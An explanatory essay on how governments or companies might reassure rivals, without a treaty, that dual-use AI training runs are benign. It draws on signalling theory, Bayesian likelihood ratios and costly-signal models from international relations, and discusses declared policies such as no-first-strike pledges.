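# Unilateral reassurance about dual-use AI work: showing benign purpose without a treaty

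## Why a commercial training run does not reveal its purpose

Reassurance, in international relations, is an attempt to convince a rival that one does not intend to harm it. Governments have often tried to reassure rivals through treaties, in which both sides accept limits and let inspectors check compliance. A unilateral measure is a step that a government or company takes without a treaty and without requiring anything from the rival in return. Work on artificial intelligence (AI) calls for such steps because it is dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and military uses, and because a treaty on it would be hard to verify. These features also make unilateral reassurance difficult, since training a new model, the most expensive part of the work, looks much the same from outside whether its owner wants to sell a product or gain an advantage over another state. Most writing on the problem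 focuses on the United States and China.

### One model for many purposes

A training run is the long computation that produces an AI model. A frontier run, which aims to match or beat the most capable current models, uses thousands of specialised chips in a data centre for weeks or months. People in the field call this computing power "compute" and measure it in chips, chip-hours or arithmetic operations.

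*The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) describes two main stages in a training run for foundation models, the large general models on which developers build products. In pre-training, the model learns from an enormous body of data, much of it from the internet, by doing a simple task such as predicting the next word of a text. After each error, the training process slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on a far smaller, more focused dataset to make it more useful in general or better at one kind of work. A developer could take a model that recognises objects after pre-training and fine-tune it on satellite images and sensor data to spot the movements of an adversary's missiles.

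Pre-training gives no evidence for or against that use. Hickey, who wrote the paper at OpenAI, gives several such pairs: hospital diagnosis and battlefield triage, customer support and intelligence analysis, commercial logistics and military supply. The expensive, visible stage comes first, and the cheap stage that could determine the model's purpose comes later, perhaps in another building and under another owner. An inspector with full access to the data centre might therefore find no hidden purpose, because nobody had chosen one yet.

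The Chinese and US militaries are both interested in the results of commercial training runs. A Reuters review of patents, tenders and research papers found the Chinese military and its affiliates looking to AI for planning and for quick analysis of satellite and drone images (Taipei Times, 2025). *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites US defence awards, with a ceiling of $200 million, to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, all of which also sell to the public.

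### Silos, laboratories and the dead zone

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe sort dual-use technologies by two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell the military form of a technology from the civilian one. It depends on what the technology looks like, whether its makers develop the military version separately, where and how the owner deploys it, and how fast a civilian version can be converted to military use. Integration is how widely both the civilian economy and the armed forces use a technology. The more integrated the technology is, the more an inspector who comes to check one thing will learn about others.

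How easily observers can tell military from civilian uses of a technology can change over time, as it did with rockets. In the early 1960s the Soviet space and missile programmes used the same boosters and launch facilities. When the superpowers discussed a missile freeze in 1964, the Americans asked to inspect both kinds of site, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the 1970s both militaries were putting their missiles in hardened underground silos in remote places, while the space programmes kept large liquid-fuelled rockets on open pads. American analysts could now tell them apart from a distance, and the United States dropped its demand for inspections in the talks that led to limits on long-range missiles. The militaries had built the silos so that the missiles would survive an attack, and the reassurance was a side effect.

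Biotechnology is at the other end of the scale. Many of the dangerous agents are microscopic, peaceful and hostile work use much of the same equipment, and a laboratory could switch from making drugs to making pathogens without any outward sign.

In their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Vaynman and Volpe place AI in what they call the "dead zone" for arms control, where distinguishability is low and integration is high. They compare it with nuclear power. Distinguishability is low there too, because an enrichment plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material, and only inspectors can determine which. States nevertheless let in the International Atomic Energy Agency, because inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about tanks, aircraft or the wider economy. AI is more widely integrated,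 so they argue that an inspection able to determine its purpose would also expose algorithms, training data and plans for use across the economy and the armed forces.

They conclude that an atomic-style agency for AI is a fundamentally flawed idea. That conclusion assumes inspectors would need to see nearly everything. It would be weaker if a method let inspectors answer one narrow question without learning anything else, or if military systems were built to be visibly different from civilian ones, as they recommend. They also forecast that AI will cut the time needed to convert civilian systems to military use from months to hours, citing as precedent the 2020 Nagorno-Karabakh war, in which armies quickly turned commercially available drones into weapons.

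A state that acts alone faces the same two properties. It can reduce its exposure by choosing what to show, but its rival will know that the state selected the evidence.

### Where purpose begins to show

Hickey applies the idea of distinguishability separately to each stage of a model's life cycle, from raw inputs to use in the field.

| Stage | Component | How easily an outsider can tell military from civilian |
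|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Algorithms | Very low |
| Inputs | Data | Low |
| Inputs | Compute | Low to medium |
| Capabilities | What the model can do | Falls as models become more general, or more skilled in sensitive fields |
| System | Software around the model | Medium |
| System | Hardware around the model | High |
| Deployment | Who uses it, and how | Rises if military versions are specialised; falls if civilian gains spill over |

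Compute is the easiest input to observe from outside because a large run uses a lot of power and water and gives off heat, all of which satellites and sensors may detect. Those signs can show that somebody is training a large model, but they reveal nothing about the customer. An inspector would learn more from the fine-tuning data than from the pre-training data, but fine-tuning leaves a much smaller physical footprint. The finished weights are also small enough files that the owner can move them elsewhere without an outsider noticing.

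Hardware built for a narrow task gives the best clues to its purpose. Hickey's example is Aegis, an American system that shoots down short- and medium-range missiles. In 2009 Vladimir Putin could welcome the idea of Aegis in the Black Sea because it would have done little against Russian missiles, so the deployment fitted the American account that Iran was the concern. A general AI model is less reassuring, because software that can predict the path of a medium-range missile may also be able to predict the path of a longer-range one. The interceptors would still need changing, which takes time and is easier to see.

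Hickey suggests a rough ratio for deployment. If improving civilian capability by *x* per cent improves military capability by *y* per cent, a *y*/*x* near 1 means that the two are hard to separate. In 2024 he judged the ratio to be low because armed forces had hardly integrated foundation models, which were still too unreliable for many military tasks. He also expected those barriers to fall, so his judgement is weak evidence about later models.

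Military and civilian work are hardest to tell apart at the input stage, which is also, as Hickey notes, the least threatening stage. By the time military hardware and deployments make the purpose plain, the model exists and the rival has much less time to respond. A nervous government therefore has a reason to act on early, ambiguous signs.

### Why a rival might strike

The strength of that reason depends on what the rival thinks the model could do. The most extreme fear is that one state will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on the others and keep that position. A rival with this fear may consider a preventive attack, using force, sabotage or cyberattacks to stop the other state from becoming stronger later.

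*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, sets out a theory of deterrence. It argues that a state racing for a monopoly on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, endangers its rivals' survival whether it keeps control of the system or loses it. The rivals therefore have cause to disable the project before it succeeds, by covert interference with training runs, by cyberattack or, as a last resort, by physical attack on data centres. Since every government can foresee this, none should dare to try. The paper calls this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

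Reassurance about purpose answers only half of that argument. A rival that fears an accident wants evidence of safety and control, which even a developer with wholly peaceful aims may lack. Reassurance about purpose, in turn, depends on what each side can see. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats mutual threats of sabotage as a possible default among the great powers, and says stability requires sufficient visibility into the other side's projects. Without it, a state could sabotage a commercial run or overlook a military one. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the balance would also be dangerously unstable if developers hardened their projects against hackers and saboteurs, because only missile strikes would remain as a threat.

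James Fearon, in another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that a lead in AI would let a state dominate a nuclear-armed rival. He argues that the leader would need either a first strike that destroyed nearly all the rival's nuclear weapons or a near-perfect defence against them. A first strike would have to succeed through thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can rehearse. The defender can add decoys, hide weapons in submarines and on mobile launchers, or choose its moves at random so that no intelligence could predict them. North Korea has about 2 per cent of China's population and a minuscule economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon allows that AI could help an army seize marginal territory, and he does not know whether one side could disable the other's military networks while protecting its own. His argument also offers little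 reassurance to states without nuclear weapons.

Mazarr's RAND essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, raises practical objections to the theory. He argues that neither power could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that neither would know when to strike, because no obvious threshold separates a tolerable model from an intolerable one. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so no single moment would offer total dominance. He writes that Chinese experts, according to most reports, also see the competition as gradual.

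Fearon's case is sturdier because, unlike Mazarr's, it does not depend on how fast AI improves. Mazarr concedes that a single sharp threshold could change both sides' calculations. Neither argument removes the danger, since a government acts on what it believes. Karl Mueller makes this point in the same RAND volume as Fearon, and adds that companies trying to attract investment have strong reasons to exaggerate what their systems will do. A government may be trying to calm a rival while its own firms tell investors that they are about to transform the world.

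Patell and Guest list three things a rival must believe before it attacks: that a decisive advantage is possible, that the other side is on course to get one, and that the other side would use that advantage to threaten the rival's survival. If the rival doubts any of these, the other side needs to provide less reassurance.

### How a company's model becomes a state's

In 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo defeated the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. The program had no military function. Kania (2017) reported in *AlphaGo and Beyond* that the match led to high-level seminars in the Chinese military, where strategists took the result as proof that AI could one day help command forces in war.

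Xiao's Columbia dissertation, *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI*, uses more than 11,000 Chinese military publications to estimate how much would have been written about military AI if AlphaGo had not been released. It finds that the release produced a significant rise in such writing. A closer reading showed that the writers treated DeepMind's abilities as a signal of American power and private firms as an extension of the state. A count of publications measures attention, which may reflect ambition as much as alarm. The writers' interpretation is more telling, because they took a game-playing program from a commercial laboratory in Britain as evidence about the United States.

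American analysts see China in much the same way. *Red Lines* (2026), a report on Chinese AI, describes the Communist Party as collapsing the boundaries between state, military and private sector. Contract records give some basis for suspicion. In CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a study of the Chinese military's AI-related purchasing, nearly three-quarters of the 338 suppliers reported no state ownership, and these firms won 764 contracts, more than any other category. An outsider who used state ownership to identify military suppliers would miss most of them.

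Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, concludes that distinguishability depends on the country as well as the technology. It falls as firms become more subordinate to the state and as civilian and military industry become more integrated. Kot traces American export policy from the 1990s, when officials tried to approve goods for civilian users and refuse those that would directly and significantly strengthen the military, to the country-wide restrictions on advanced chips of October 2022. Because the thesis studies a single case, it cannot show how much of that change came from doubts about end use and how much from rivalry in general. It suggests, however, that a company's clean record may do little to reassure a rival that distrusts the system in which the company operates.

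### Four things a sender might want believed

A government or company that sets out to reassure such a rival could be making any of four claims:

- We have no strategic aim now.
- This run serves commercial ends.
- We will not use the result against you.
- We could not use it against you.

Evidence for one of these claims often does not support the next, and any of it does little to show benign purpose if a state with strategic aims would offer the same evidence.

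The claim that a training run is commercial is the easiest to support, because the company holds the relevant evidence: customer lists, sales accounts, fine-tuning data and records of how its chips were used. Sources of revenue can be informative. Hickey notes that Fairchild Semiconductor, an early chip maker, at one time received up to 95 per cent of its revenue from the military or NASA. But the claim can be true and still fail to reassure, because an aggressive government has every reason to let its companies train commercial models with their customers' money and then use those models for its own purposes.

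Evidence of whether a state now has a strategic aim would have to come from internal records of its plans and orders, such as budgets, contracts, minutes and the tasks that military units have set for a model. A selection of these records would prove little, and a complete set would reveal more than any government is likely to allow. A company can answer for its own board but may not know what its country's defence ministry intends. Even convincing evidence would soon go out of date because of what Patell and Guest call "type shift": leaders change, and the same leaders may want different things once dominance comes within reach.

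A state's promise about future use needs evidence that the state would lose something by breaking its word, and that the loss would still matter after AI had made it far stronger. Patell and Guest call the risk that it would no longer matter "power shift". This risk weakens many costly signals, which are acts that are supposed to be informative because of what the sender gives up. A state is better placed than a company to make such a promise, because only the state can commit its own armed forces. A company can turn down military work, but it cannot bind the government that may later buy, borrow or demand its model.

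The claim of incapacity is the most valuable of the four because it does not depend on anyone's motives. Its evidence is technical. The rival would have to examine whatever blocks the harmful use, satisfy itself that cheap fine-tuning could not remove the block, and rule out an unrestricted copy of the weights elsewhere. The company would have to build the mechanism, and the state would have to let foreigners examine it. For the worst uses, though, a nuclear-armed rival may already have better evidence than the company or the state could supply. If Fearon is right, the rival's own submarines and mobile launchers protect it from conquest, and it can inspect those at any time.

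## What makes a signal believable: the arithmetic

A rival that cannot count on its own defences has to decide how far a reassuring act should change its mind. Models of signalling simplify that decision by supposing that a sender is either aggressive, and would exploit a lead in AI against its rival, or restrained, and would not. Only the sender knows its type, so the rival has to judge from what the sender says and does. The value of a signal therefore depends on how often each type would send it.

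### How far a signal should move a rival

We can calculate this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. In an invented example, a rival sees a 20 per cent chance that the sender is aggressive. Exploitation by an aggressive sender would do the rival 100 units of harm, and launching a preventive attack would do it 10. If the rival holds back, its expected harm is 100 multiplied by the chance that the sender is aggressive, so holding back makes sense only if that chance is 10 per cent or less. At 20 per cent the expected harm is 20, so the rival attacks.

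Now suppose the sender does something reassuring that 90 per cent of restrained senders would do and 30 per cent of aggressive senders would copy. Theorists call this copying mimicry. Out of 1,000 possible senders, 800 are restrained and 720 of those give the signal. The other 200 are aggressive and 60 of those give it. A rival that sees the signal faces one of 780 senders, 60 of them aggressive, so the risk falls to 7.7 per cent and the rival holds back.

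The calculation is easier in odds. The rival starts at 4 to 1 in favour of restraint. It multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance that a restrained sender would give the signal divided by the chance that an aggressive one would. Here the ratio is 90 divided by 30, or 3, so the odds rise to 12 to 1. The rival needs odds of at least 9 to 1 to hold back, so a ratio of 2.25 or more is enough. If an aggressive sender's chance of giving the signal exceeds 40 per cent, the ratio drops below 2.25 and the signal is no longer enough, even though restrained senders still give it about twice as often. At a ratio of 1 the rival learns nothing. Cheap talk, a statement someone can make without losing anything whether it is true or false, tends to have a ratio close to 1, because an aggressive sender has good reason to make it too.

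The ratio a sender needs also depends on the rival's fears. A rival that started at even odds would require a ratio of 9. One that started at 20 per cent but expected to lose 1,000 if exploited would hold back only if the risk were 1 per cent or lower, which would require a ratio of nearly 25. A measure that reassures one government could therefore fail to reassure another.

The absence of a signal is also evidence. In the example, 80 restrained and 140 aggressive senders would not give the signal, so a rival that expected one and did not get it should put the risk that the sender is aggressive at 64 per cent. A restrained sender that finds the measure too awkward or expensive therefore looks worse than if nobody had thought of it.

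Mimicry is unlikely to stay at 30 per cent. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2026) models two groups whose members meet over many generations and can make a sacrifice to reassure each other. If the sacrifice is too small, bad types copy it until it no longer reassures anyone, and if it is too large, nobody makes it. In between, bad types copy it just often enough to leave the receiver undecided. In the running example, that means mimicry of 40 per cent, at which the risk is exactly 10 per cent. A rival should therefore expect a signal that works to attract more imitators.

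### Four ways to pay

A costly signal is informative only if an aggressive sender would be less willing than a benign one to bear the cost. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two methods. Leaders can sink costs, by spending something now that they will not get back, or tie their hands, by arranging to suffer later if they break their word. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that these methods differ both in when the sender bears the cost and in whether the sender's later conduct affects it. Varying the two properties separately gives four kinds of cost.

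| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Effect of later conduct | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | None | Money spent on mobilising troops |
| Installment | Later | None | Upkeep of a nuclear base in an ally's territory |
| Reducible | Now | Keeping one's word recovers some of the cost | Bomb shelters, which make a threatened war less costly to fight |
| Tied hands | Later | Breaking one's word triggers the cost | A public commitment that voters would punish a leader for breaking |

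Real measures usually combine more than one type of cost. In Quek's example, building the base is a sunk cost, while guarding and maintaining it are installment costs. Unlike sunk costs, installments leave room for doubt because the sender might stop paying, so it may need to tie its hands to make the future payments believable.

The examples for sunk, installment and reducible costs come from signalling resolve, meaning a willingness to fight. For reassurance, a reducible cost must instead be one that the sender recovers by keeping the peace. Patell and Guest suggest escrow, in which a third party holds assets that the sender forfeits if it breaks its promise.

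Reassurance also requires more sacrifice from a sincere sender than a threat does. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, points out that a leader who really will fight loses nothing by promising to, since only a leader who backs down is penalised. Pure tied-hands signals of this kind, which penalise only those who break their word, seem scarce in reassurance. Most of the recognised measures, such as cutting forces or forgoing an easy expansion, leave even a well-meaning state more exposed to third parties. Restrained senders therefore hesitate or send a weaker signal, which an aggressive sender can copy with little loss.

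### When the prize is domination

Patell and Guest put the four costs into a game about AI. The sender, whose type is fixed, chooses a signal. The rival sees it and either attacks or waits. If the rival waits, the sender acquires a decisive strategic advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. Using the numbers above (the paper uses symbols), each side loses 10 if the rival attacks. If the sender exploits its advantage, the rival loses 100, while an aggressive sender gains 50 and a restrained one gains nothing. Peace counts as zero for both sides.

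Sunk costs fail badly here. An aggressive sender that copies the signal and escapes attack gets 50 minus the signal's cost. If it does not copy, the rival attacks and it loses 10, so copying is worthwhile until the signal costs more than 60. A restrained sender has no use for domination, so the signal only spares it an attack that would cost it 10, and it will spend at most 10. An aggressive sender would accept any cost that a restrained sender would, and more gladly. A signal costing 30 would, if anything, count against the sender, since only an aggressive one could find it worth sending. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

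Adding the peaceful benefits of AI to the game would not close the gap, because both types would have more reason to avoid an attack and both limits would rise by the same amount.

The result depends on the signal costing both types the same. In Michael Spence's original theory of signalling in markets, which Quek takes as the ancestor of this work, a signal's cost varies with the quality of what the seller offers. If the cost could vary here, a believable signal that cost a restrained sender 10 would have to cost an aggressive one at least 60. On these numbers, a useful test of any sacrifice is whether it would hurt an aggressor at least six times as much as a restrained sender. Giving up money would fail because it would hurt both about equally, but giving up a capability that is useful only for domination might pass.

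A sender ties its hands by arranging a penalty that it suffers only if it exploits its advantage. Exploitation is then worth 50 minus the penalty to an aggressive sender, so a penalty of 50 or more leaves it nothing to gain by exploiting. Both types of sender accept this arrangement, neither exploits its advantage, and the rival has no reason to attack.

The rival has learned nothing about the sender's type, because an aggressive sender will also accept the penalty if doing so secures peace. It can then behave and finish with at least zero, which is better than losing 10 to an attack. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the rival still sees a 20 per cent chance that the sender is aggressive. The rival can tolerate that risk because the penalty binds an aggressive sender as firmly as a restrained one. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, describes Fearon's tying hands as a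 form of commitment and his sinking costs as a form of signalling, and says that earlier writing often confused the two. Anyone judging a reassurance should therefore ask which it is meant to be. Evidence about character needs a high ratio, while a binding penalty can work with a ratio of 1 if the rival believes that it is large enough and that the sender cannot escape it.

Reducible costs have the same effect at the same amount. A deposit of 50 that the sender forfeits by exploiting its advantage deters both types from exploiting it. In Patell and Guest's version, however, the sender also loses the deposit if the rival attacks anyway, so a restrained sender would lose 60 instead of 10. It should post the deposit only if it thinks the chance of an attack afterwards is below one in six.

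The two types can separate in one special case, where an aggressive sender finds leaving its advantage unused at least as bad as a war now, a loss of 10 or more. It might feel this way because the rival would perhaps build its own powerful AI and wipe the advantage out. If the tied-hands penalty is also at least 60, an aggressive sender would rather face the attack than accept the penalty, so refusing would expose it. A large enough deposit can separate the types in similar circumstances, but sunk costs still cannot. However, a government that prefers immediate war to an unused lead is a rather odd one to plan around, and the penalty has to be larger than one that would already have bound it.

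### Power shift and type shift

This arithmetic assumes that a penalty worth 50 today will still be worth 50 when it applies. The power-shift problem is that it may be worth much less by then. If the sender's economy grew tenfold, forfeiting the same sum would be like losing 5 today, and an aggressive sender would readily pay it. Penalties imposed by other countries would also weaken, since a state with a decisive advantage depends less on trade, allies and goodwill. Patell and Guest doubt that reputation would stop mattering entirely, because a country might still prefer being admired and rich to ruling as a tyrant, but they do not expect that preference to be enough on its own.

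Yoder describes a more ordinary version of the problem. A rising state is weak at first, so it has good reason to behave well around stronger neighbours, whatever it wants in the long run. American observers in the early 2000s saw little attempt by China to overturn the existing order, but some noted that a hostile China would have behaved the same way to avoid containment while it grew. The likelihood ratio of good behaviour falls towards 1 when even a hostile state would be foolish to misbehave. Although a power shift makes a rising state's reassurances less credible, it makes its threats more credible, because a state willing to fight over something today will be more willing when it is stronger.

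The other problem is type shift, in which a restrained sender later turns aggressive. If a signal had proved beyond doubt that the sender was restrained, the rival in the example could tolerate a 10 per cent chance of such a shift before the advantage arrived. Patell and Guest derive this limit by dividing the loss from an attack by the loss from exploitation. After a realistic signal, the risk that the sender is already aggressive is still 7.7 per cent, so a chance of more than 2.5 per cent that a restrained sender later turns aggressive pushes the total past 10. If the chance of a shift were 1 per cent a year, the margin would be gone in about two and a half years, which is shorter than most terms of office.

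Patell and Guest apply the 10 per cent limit to tied hands as well, but it seems too strict there. A penalty that deters today's aggressive type would also deter a restrained sender that later became aggressive. Type shift undermines this deterrent only if the new leaders want domination more than the old aggressive type did, or if they find a way to cancel the penalty. Evidence of good character lacks this protection because it describes the people now in charge and does not constrain their successors.

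### Kydd's more hopeful game

Kydd (2000) reached a much more encouraging result in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*. He showed that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate. He went further in a 2005 book, arguing that states that want only security can find suitable signals "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with".

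*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) sets out the game with simple payoffs. (A security dilemma arises when states that want only safety arm against each other out of mistrust.) Two states meet twice, and each time they choose simultaneously whether to cooperate or defect. If both defect, each gets 0, and a state that cooperates while the other defects gets −1. A restrained state gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting a cooperative partner, while an aggressive state gets 1 from mutual cooperation and 2 from exploitation. The second meeting is the important one, and the stakes of the first are those of the second multiplied by some factor.

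Whether the signal is believable depends on that multiple. Suppose mistrust is far deeper than in the earlier example, with each side seeing only a 20 per cent chance that the other is restrained. The table gives what each type can expect over both rounds if its partner would treat first-round cooperation as proof of restraint.

| First-round stakes, as a share of the second | Restrained state: cooperate or defect | Aggressive state: cooperate or defect | What happens |
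|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.36 or 0.02 | 0.34 or 0.04 | Aggressive states copy, so cooperation proves little |
| 0.5 | 0.20 or 0.10 | 0.10 or 0.20 | Only restrained states cooperate |
| 1.0 | 0.00 or 0.20 | −0.20 or 0.40 | Nobody dares to cooperate |

In Kydd's two-round model, an aggressive state gives up almost nothing by cooperating in a trivial first round, and it gains a chance to cheat when more is at stake. If the first round is as important as the second, even a restrained state is too afraid of being cheated to cooperate. If the first round is half as important, an aggressive state prefers to cheat immediately, while a restrained state will still risk cooperating. Both types suffer equally when a partner cheats them, but only the aggressive type gives up something it wants by cooperating, so there is always a level of risk that restrained states will accept and aggressive ones will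 not.

Offensive realists, who hold that great powers must assume the worst of one another, reject this. They object that cooperative signals are either too dangerous for a frightened state to send or so safe that hostile states send them too, which Yoder and Haynes call the "Goldilocks problem". Kydd has the stronger logical case, because there is always a level in between. However, the range that works can be very narrow. With the payoffs above and trust at 20 per cent, it runs from 0.40 to 0.67 of the second-round stakes. At 5 per cent trust, it runs from 0.10 to 0.11. To choose a signal within a range that narrow, a government would need to know how much its rival trusts it and how much the rival values each issue, far more precisely than any government does. Yoder and Haynes's laboratory subjects cooperated most readily at medium stakes, though less often than the model predicts.

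Scholars also disagree about whether anyone can know a great power's intentions. Sebastian Rosato argued in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* that no one can, and Glaser, Kydd and colleagues replied in *Correspondence* (2015). Rosato's later chapter *Against Optimism* disputes, among other things, that many weak clues can add up to a reliable one. Bayes' rule shows when they can. If clues are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, so four clues with a weak ratio of 1.3 each come to nearly 2.9, enough to stop the attack in the first example. But clues that an aggressive government produces on purpose are not independent. A government that has decided to look harmless will publish the friendly policy, host the conference and sign the joint statement, so all three together may be worth little more than one. Clues are worth more when they come from people who do not take orders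 from the same office.

Yoder takes a position between the two camps. He thinks reassurance is systematically harder than showing resolve but possible under some conditions, which the receiver can help create. For example, if the receiver applies limited containment whatever the sender does, an aggressive sender gains less by pretending to be harmless, so fewer will pretend.

### Why the models disagree

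In Kydd's game, an aggressive state could grab something in the first round, so leaving it alone is a real sacrifice. Patell and Guest's game offers nothing to grab until the end. An aggressive sender bears the same burden as a restrained one and gives up nothing by waiting.

The final prize differs too. Kydd's is limited, and an aggressive state wins it only if its partner is still cooperating, so a rival that stays on guard can protect itself. Patell and Guest assume an advantage so complete that a state can exploit it with almost no risk and no later round in which to be punished. We can approximate this in Kydd's game by making the second round's stakes enormous. A chip-trade agreement or a shared safety test is then worth a tiny fraction of what comes later, and the players stay in the top row of the table, where aggressive states copy benign ones. At 20 per cent trust, the first round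 would have to be worth two-fifths of a decisive strategic advantage for them to leave that row, and it is hard to think of anything a government could offer today that is worth so much.

So the choice between the models depends largely on how AI develops. If Mazarr is right that progress will come in many small steps, uneven across fields, then each step should offer an aggressive state some partial gain at its rival's expense. Passing up these gains repeatedly would mean giving up something an aggressive state wants and a restrained state does not, so a record of doing so is evidence of restraint. If one lead suddenly decides everything, the rival can learn very little from the record before that moment.

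Doubt that a decisive advantage will ever appear also helps because it lowers a rival's expected loss from holding back. A rival that sees only a 50% chance of such an advantage should halve that loss. In the first example, the loss falls from 20 to 10, and the rival no longer attacks even without a signal. Patell and Guest's proofs leave out this doubt, and they don't show that costly signals never work in AI.

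But repetition alone is not enough to make reassurance work. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) models the race between the United States and China as a series of games. The simplest ends in mutual sabotage, although cooperation would bring the most growth. Adding repeated play makes the competition worse, as do sudden "wonder weapons" and the option of striking first. Root starts from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side prefers to cheat whatever the other does. In Kydd's terms, both players are aggressive, so neither has good intentions to reveal. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds dangers that both countries share, such as misuse or loss of control, because both then have an interest in avoiding them.

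In Kydd's model, the states also move together, and a restrained state benefits from its partner's cooperation. A state that acts alone may gain nothing except not being attacked. This is why a restrained sender in Patell and Guest's game will accept a loss of at most 10 to send the signal.

### What indistinguishability does to the four claims

Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argued that states can reveal their motives without endangering themselves only when offensive and defensive forces look different and neither has the advantage. If defence is much stronger, every state buys defensive weapons, so buying them reveals nothing. If the two look alike, a rival cannot tell which it is seeing, and this problem is acute for general AI models.

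The claim that a run serves commercial ends shows the effect on the likelihood ratio most clearly. Customer contracts and sales accounts may prove the claim true, but an aggressive government's companies would have them too. If 95 per cent of restrained senders and 90 per cent of aggressive ones could produce these records, the ratio is about 1.06, and the risk in the first example falls from 20 per cent to 19. Missile silos were much stronger evidence in the 1970s. If only 10 per cent of aggressive senders could have done without them, their absence would have had a ratio of about 9.

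Watching the training also does not support a government's claim that it currently has no strategic aim, because training looks the same whether the government is benign or aggressive. A complete set of internal plans and orders could have a higher likelihood ratio, since an aggressive government would have trouble running a large programme without documents that reveal its aim. A selection of documents would not, because an aggressive government can usually find some harmless minutes to release.

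A promise not to use the result against the rival can work even if the rival cannot tell one kind of training run from another (a ratio of 1), provided that a penalty binds both types of sender and survives the shift in power. Telling benign from aggressive conduct becomes a problem again when someone has to decide whether the sender has broken its promise. An invasion would be obvious, but quiet use of a commercial model to plan cyberattacks might never trigger the penalty, and an aggressive sender would take that into account before signing.

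The claim of incapacity can have a high ratio even for a general-purpose technology, because an aggressive sender that truly gave up the ability to do harm would no longer be a threat. To remain a threat, it would have to fake the claim, either with a block that fine-tuning would remove or by hiding a second system. Indistinguishability lowers the ratio only to the extent that it helps such fakes pass. If nine in ten restrained senders could satisfy the rival on both points, but only one in five aggressive senders could do so by cheating, the ratio would be 4.5 and the risk in the first example would fall to about 5 per cent.

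## Declaring a policy and making it hard to reverse

A penalty can restrain an aggressive government even if its rival learns nothing about its intentions, but someone must first define what would trigger the penalty, which a declared policy can do. In a brief on costly signals, CSET lists unilateral policy statements and public commitments to test models among the ways to tie one's hands. These work only if others can tell when the sender has broken them and can punish it. Most declarations about AI are too vague for others to tell when they have been broken.

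### What a declaration has to settle

Here are two declarations that a government might make, both invented.

| Point to settle | Vague declaration | Specific declaration |
|---|---|---|
| The act forsworn | We develop AI for peaceful purposes. | We will not use AI, or any weapon designed with it, to disable another state's nuclear forces or their command networks unless that state attacks us first. |
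| Those bound | Our nation stands by this principle. | This binds the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and any company working for them, in open and secret programmes alike. |
| How a breach would come to light | We will be transparent. | An independent inspector will have access to every such programme and will report to the legislature twice a year. |
| The cost of a breach | We take our responsibilities seriously. | An official who orders a breach commits a crime, and the programme loses its funding. |
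| How to change the policy | (Nothing) | Only the legislature can change this, after a year's public notice. |

An aggressive government could make the first declaration and never break it, because almost any government will describe its own armed forces as peaceful. It could break the second, which also addresses what a nuclear-armed rival has most reason to fear, the loss of its deterrent.

The weak point of the specific version is its exception for self-defence, which governments can stretch. Patell and Guest note that the United States partly justified its 2025 air strikes on Iran's nuclear programme as helping to defend another nation, and that a government could excuse an AI-enabled attack in the same way. A stricter text would allow the sender to respond only to an armed attack on its own territory or forces, though the sender's allies would probably object.

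How well a penalty deters a breach depends on both its size and the chance of detection. The penalty of 50 that deterred an aggressive sender in the earlier example is large enough only if it is certain to be imposed. If there is a one-in-four chance that outsiders will notice the breach and enforce the penalty, the penalty has to be 200. Doubling the chance of detection therefore deters as much as doubling the penalty, and may be easier to arrange.

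### Pledges a government could make

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to preempt each other's AI progress. Washington could adopt this as official doctrine and be open about its posture. The pledge would rule out attacks on the rival's data centres and training runs, but would not limit how the United States uses its own models. It would therefore not protect Chinese leaders who fear American AI, although it would give them less reason to rush or hide their own projects. Mazarr concedes that the two governments trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem, and treats the pledge as a baseline for further measures.

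The pledge is also a small concession if Mazarr is right that such attacks are impractical. Pledging not to commit covert sabotage would be a larger one because sabotage is easier to carry out, but a breach would be hard to prove, since a corrupted training run can look like an engineering failure.

Patell and Guest propose a no-first-strike policy to address the fear of American AI itself. By a first strike they mean a preemptive attack, nuclear or otherwise, designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation. The president could announce the policy in a National Security Memorandum, or the Pentagon could write it into its Standing Rules of Engagement, which govern when forces may fire. A later administration could cancel either one without asking Congress. A rival might also take a new rule on AI-derived weapons as a sign that such weapons were close. The nearest precedent is discouraging.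 China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, but American officials have long doubted that the promise would survive a crisis.

Legislation is harder to cancel. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, a president who sends forces into hostilities without prior approval must report to Congress within 48 hours and end the operation within 60 days unless Congress authorises it. Presidents have found ways round this. Government lawyers argued that the bombing of Libya in 2011 did not count as "hostilities", and that the 2018 strikes on Syria did not amount to war in the constitutional sense.

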